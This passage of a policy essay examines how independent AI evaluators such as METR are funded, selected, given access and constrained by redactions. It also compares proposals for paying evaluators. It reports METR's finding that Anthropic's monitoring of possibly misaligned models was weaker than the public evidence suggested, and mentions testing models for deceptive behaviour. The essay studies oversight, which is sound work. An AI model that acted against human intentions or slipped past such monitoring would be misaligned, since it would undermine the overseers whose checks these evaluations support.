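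Donors can bias an evaluator too. Some of METR's donors, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, care a great deal about AI catastrophe, and an evaluator that relied on them might feel some pressure to find danger. In its autumn 2026 reviews of Anthropic, METR agreed with the company that the risk was low, which is modest evidence that this pressure hasn't determined its verdicts.

Apollo Research, a group founded in London that tests models for deceptive behaviour, also started with charitable funding. It has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, which it can do only with the companies' permission.

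Taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, so neither needs developers' money. But both test unreleased models by agreement, and a developer can decline. Their promises of confidentiality also limit what they can publish. Ministers and Congress control their budgets and can restrict their work by withholding funds.

Developers also bring in commercial firms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consultancy Accenture as one of its evaluators, along with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators that hold its shares. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival, but in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to bring Claude to large organisations. Because Accenture helps to sell Claude, it has a commercial reason to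 prefer favourable findings. Tests of independence that cover only shareholdings or financial dependence would miss such an interest.

### Why access can work like money

People read an evaluator's reports because the evaluator has seen things they haven't. If a developer cuts off access, the evaluator loses the material for its reports, and its donors lose much of their reason to give. A developer can also apply pressure without cutting off access, by answering questions slowly, handing over a model a week before release instead of a month, or offering the next interesting project to a friendlier group.

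An evaluator with more access has more to lose. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. By mid-October six METR employees had started. Anthropic supplied their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

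Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Financial auditors face stricter rules, under which having lived with or dated someone they audit would generally be a conflict of interest.

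Amodei compared the plan to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its employees. The comparison supports Gyges on one important point, because a bank can't remove its supervisors, while a company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it wants. Expelling METR after welcoming it so publicly would hurt Anthropic's reputation, but the company might consider that damage minor compared with a report that threatened a major release.

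Even so, keeping evaluators at a distance from developers would make model updates harder to detect. An evaluator who receives only a finished model may never learn that the developer has changed it, while one who can follow the training may notice a change that the developer considers too minor to report. Following the training could therefore fill some of the gap between Anthropic's risk reports, when an ordinary update can go undescribed for about seven months.

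A developer also has less leverage when several companies take part at once. In a pilot study in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR assess the risk from AI agents used inside their companies. If one had withdrawn, its absence would have been conspicuous because the others were still taking part. METR's report on the study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

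### What METR saw at Anthropic and what it could publish

METR published two sets of findings about Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, on very different terms. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered the risk that Anthropic's models would act against human intentions where they could do serious damage. METR had agreed to write this review before Anthropic offered employee-like access. The November work examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

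| | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal version of the August risk report | The private report and extensive other unpublished data |
| Anthropic's power over the text | Could veto the review or redact any part of it | Could redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative about research acceleration |
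| METR's view of the risk | Probably low | Low, but the models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

In October METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but rejected much of its argument. Jurkovic and colleagues attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

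When a model is updated, METR's reason for judging the risk low matters more than the shared verdict. A low-risk finding based on working safeguards may still hold after a modest gain in ability, but one based on the model's inability to do much harm becomes weaker with every gain.

A company's veto over a review can make the reviewer cautious even if the company never uses it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that they made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments on the text but changed none of their conclusions during its review. The published criticism is harsh enough to make this claim believable, but a mild review written under the same terms would be harder to judge.

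The stated terms were better in November. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic could not veto what the embedded team published. Yet outsiders saw less of the important evidence than these terms might suggest. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that redactions had occurred and state whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

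Anthropic had a reasonable motive for at least some of the redactions, since publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the risk that METR was assessing. But the redactions also protect Anthropic from its competitors, and readers can't tell the two motives apart. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside scientists, who might have interpreted it differently, couldn't see it.

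In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published in September, Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers can judge the evaluators as well as the company (Cotra, 2026). If a team publishes only a verdict, readers can't easily tell whether its investigation was rigorous or friendly to the company. Cotra also thinks current talk of "auditing" is premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. An AI evaluator often has to work out what the company is claiming before testing it.

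A second evaluator with access to the unredacted evidence could do some of what Cotra wants from the public. It could publish whether it agreed with the first team's interpretation without revealing the secrets. Someone other than Anthropic would have to choose the second team, because Anthropic could otherwise pick two lenient teams.

In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Developers use such thresholds to decide when to take further precautions, so a disagreement about whether a model has crossed one can have practical consequences even when both sides agree that the current risk is low.

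A reviewer with no legal power can still change what a company does. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report for not adequately supporting its conclusion about automated research. METR then updated its review in anticipation of changes to the report, and expected Anthropic to publish a version with similar content. This worked because Anthropic was willing to make the changes.

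### Rules for choosing reviewers

In its own rules for outside reviews of its risk reports, Anthropic asks for reviewers with experience of testing for dangerous abilities and reasons to be candid. It rules out any team that depends "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for its income, reputation and success. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and none of those people may be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone who works there. The ban on personal conflicts also covers everyone above the reviewers in their organisation's chain of command.

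The word "entirely" leaves a large gap in the rule. An organisation that earned 90% of its income from AI developers and 10% from banks would not depend entirely on developers, though losing them would ruin it. METR satisfies the rule easily because donors provide its revenue. But much of METR's success depends on access, and the rule would cover that dependence only if everything else its success depended on also came from AI companies.

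To choose a reviewer, Anthropic's managers consult the board and need the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. Anthropic therefore has less control over the choice of its reviewer than PIP had over the choice of its certifier. The reviewer gets the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers may criticise Anthropic's conduct and redactions, as long as they keep confidential information secret.

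Anthropic has to arrange a full review only when a report both covers models that have crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and is redacted in ways that prevent readers from judging the risk themselves. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The trust can ask for a review at any other time, and Anthropic can volunteer for one, as it did in 2026. Still, the duty to arrange one takes effect latest when evidence of a crossing is disputed, and METR's November review shows that such disputes have begun.

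The EU's code of practice goes further. A developer that signs it must normally have independent external evaluators assess a model's systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators need relevant expertise and good information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets. The developer can go without them if the model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed, or if the developer searches properly and can't find anyone qualified.

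Exempting developers who search for evaluators and find none is practical, because a rule that nobody could satisfy would stop releases needlessly. But the exemption also lowers the standard when evaluators are scarce, which is when more developers need them. Under both the code and Anthropic's policy, the developer appoints its own evaluators.

### Proposals for paying evaluators

Some reformers want governments to license private verifiers. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a version of this in 2019. The government would set the results it wanted, license private regulators to achieve them and take away the licence of any that failed. Developers would choose one of the licensed regulators and pay it. SB 813, a Californian bill introduced in 2025, took a similar approach. Competition might produce better tests than a single agency would,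 but the EU's notified bodies also compete under government authorisation, and the one that audited PIP missed the company's fraud.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. AVERI relies on donations. It works on standards for audits, such as how much access an auditor needs to support a given level of confidence, but doesn't audit companies itself. Brundage hopes that insurers, investors and large customers will demand audits even if no law requires them. Common standards would make a shallow audit easier to recognise, though they wouldn't stop a developer from looking for a lenient auditor who met them.

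The Ada Lovelace Institute's idea of mandatory industry fees could make AI companies fund evaluations without letting them choose the evaluators, if a public body collected the money and assigned the evaluators. Of the proposals, this is the closest to the system that made auditors more honest in Gujarat, provided the public body also paid for repeat checks.

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which became public when Politico obtained it in October 2026, would let developers pay their evaluators directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each lab and its frontier models. A lab could pay them if the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". Evaluators who found an imminent danger of a listed kind would have to tell the department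 within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence.

In November, Amodei outlined his own proposed legislation, which included outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the closest working example, so the table uses it to represent that proposal.

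| Proposal | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Does payment depend on the verdict? | Who may publish | Who checks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private verifiers | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Future work may | Depends on the licence | The government, by withdrawing licences |
| Audits to AVERI's standards | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Future work may | Depends on the contract | Anyone who insists on the standards |
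| Levy with assigned evaluators | A public body | All developers, by law | No | The public body or the evaluator | The public body, ideally with repeat tests |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Probably the developer | The developer may | Not this payment, but future work may | Evaluators must report imminent dangers to the government | The government registers evaluators but does not license them |
| Evaluators inside labs, as at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | No, though access may | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | Readers, as far as the evidence is public |

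Anthropic's draft sensibly bans contingent payment, but this addresses only the crudest form of bias. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million for each annual assessment and normally has a 90% chance of being hired again. It can expect an average of nine more contracts. If a harsh report reduces its chance of the next renewal to 50%, after which the odds return to normal, it can expect only five. Even though the developer pays this year's fee in full, the report costs the evaluator an average of four future contracts, or $8 million. If a public body assigned the work, the developer could no longer penalize the evaluator this way.

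The 72-hour rule has more to recommend it, because evaluators would be legally required to report the worst findings to the government, and developers couldn't use confidentiality agreements to keep those findings secret. But the duty covers only imminent dangers. If an update weakened a model's filters without creating an immediate threat, the evaluator wouldn't have to report it.

The government could also do little with many of the reports it did receive. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the draft would let it block a model only if the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, and it would have to convince a court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already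 before Congress, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, finds the draft stronger than that bill in some ways and weaker in others, but has a larger objection that the draft would override so much state law that it might be no better than passing nothing. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

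The main weakness of Anthropic's present arrangement is that the company can end it at will. A law requiring evaluators inside labs would fix this, but it would help only if the company also lost the power to choose replacements. Otherwise, the company could always have an evaluator on site but replace any who annoyed it.

### Too few people who can do the work

All these proposals need skilled evaluators, who are harder to find than the money to fund them. METR (2025) sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face its rules on systemic risk. If a permanent team at each company cost as much as one of METR's lines of work, the total would be $25 million to $75 million a year. American drug companies paid the FDA about 20 times the higher figure in 2025.

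Evaluators are scarce. Placing a team of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, at each of 5 to 15 companies would require 30 to 90 people. METR lists 25 technical staff apart from its leaders, and teams of six at the four companies in its pilot would occupy 24 of them. Anthropic acknowledges that no well-established organisations exist to review its reports.

The experts the European Commission appointed to draft the code wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They admired how Britain's AI Security Institute had recruited people from leading labs by approaching them directly, hiring quickly and paying far more than government usually does. People recruited from labs bring knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere, but they also have friends at their old labs and loyalties to them, sometimes own shares in them, and may want to go back.

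A strict independence rule that excluded everyone with a former colleague or close friend at a frontier lab would therefore exclude many of the people who know how evaluations go wrong. Regulators could instead require evaluators to sell their shares and keep them away from companies where they have close personal ties, while still allowing professional acquaintances. A longer-term solution is to train more evaluators, which a levy could fund. Hugging Face is in early talks to become an evaluator for Anthropic. Its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said in comments that EconoTimes relayed from TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would let less experienced staff check some of the experts' work.

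### When the government pays

Publicly funded evaluators don't depend on developers for money, but politicians can change their priorities. In 2025 the British and American governments both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes and changed the institutes' priorities. A new minister could do the same to a body that assigned evaluators. The American institute, now called CAISI, is also part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American companies abroad and may not welcome a finding that one of them has built a dangerous product. Anthropic's draft bill would send the most serious findings to the same department.

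A levy wouldn't solve this by itself, since the FDA's fees didn't protect it from layoffs in 2025. Fixed terms for the people in charge would help, as would a legal duty to publish findings, with limited exceptions for secrets. Having several funders may also help. METR receives money from a British government body, an EU office and many private donors, so no single government could close it by cutting its funding, though any of the companies it studies could still refuse to give it access.
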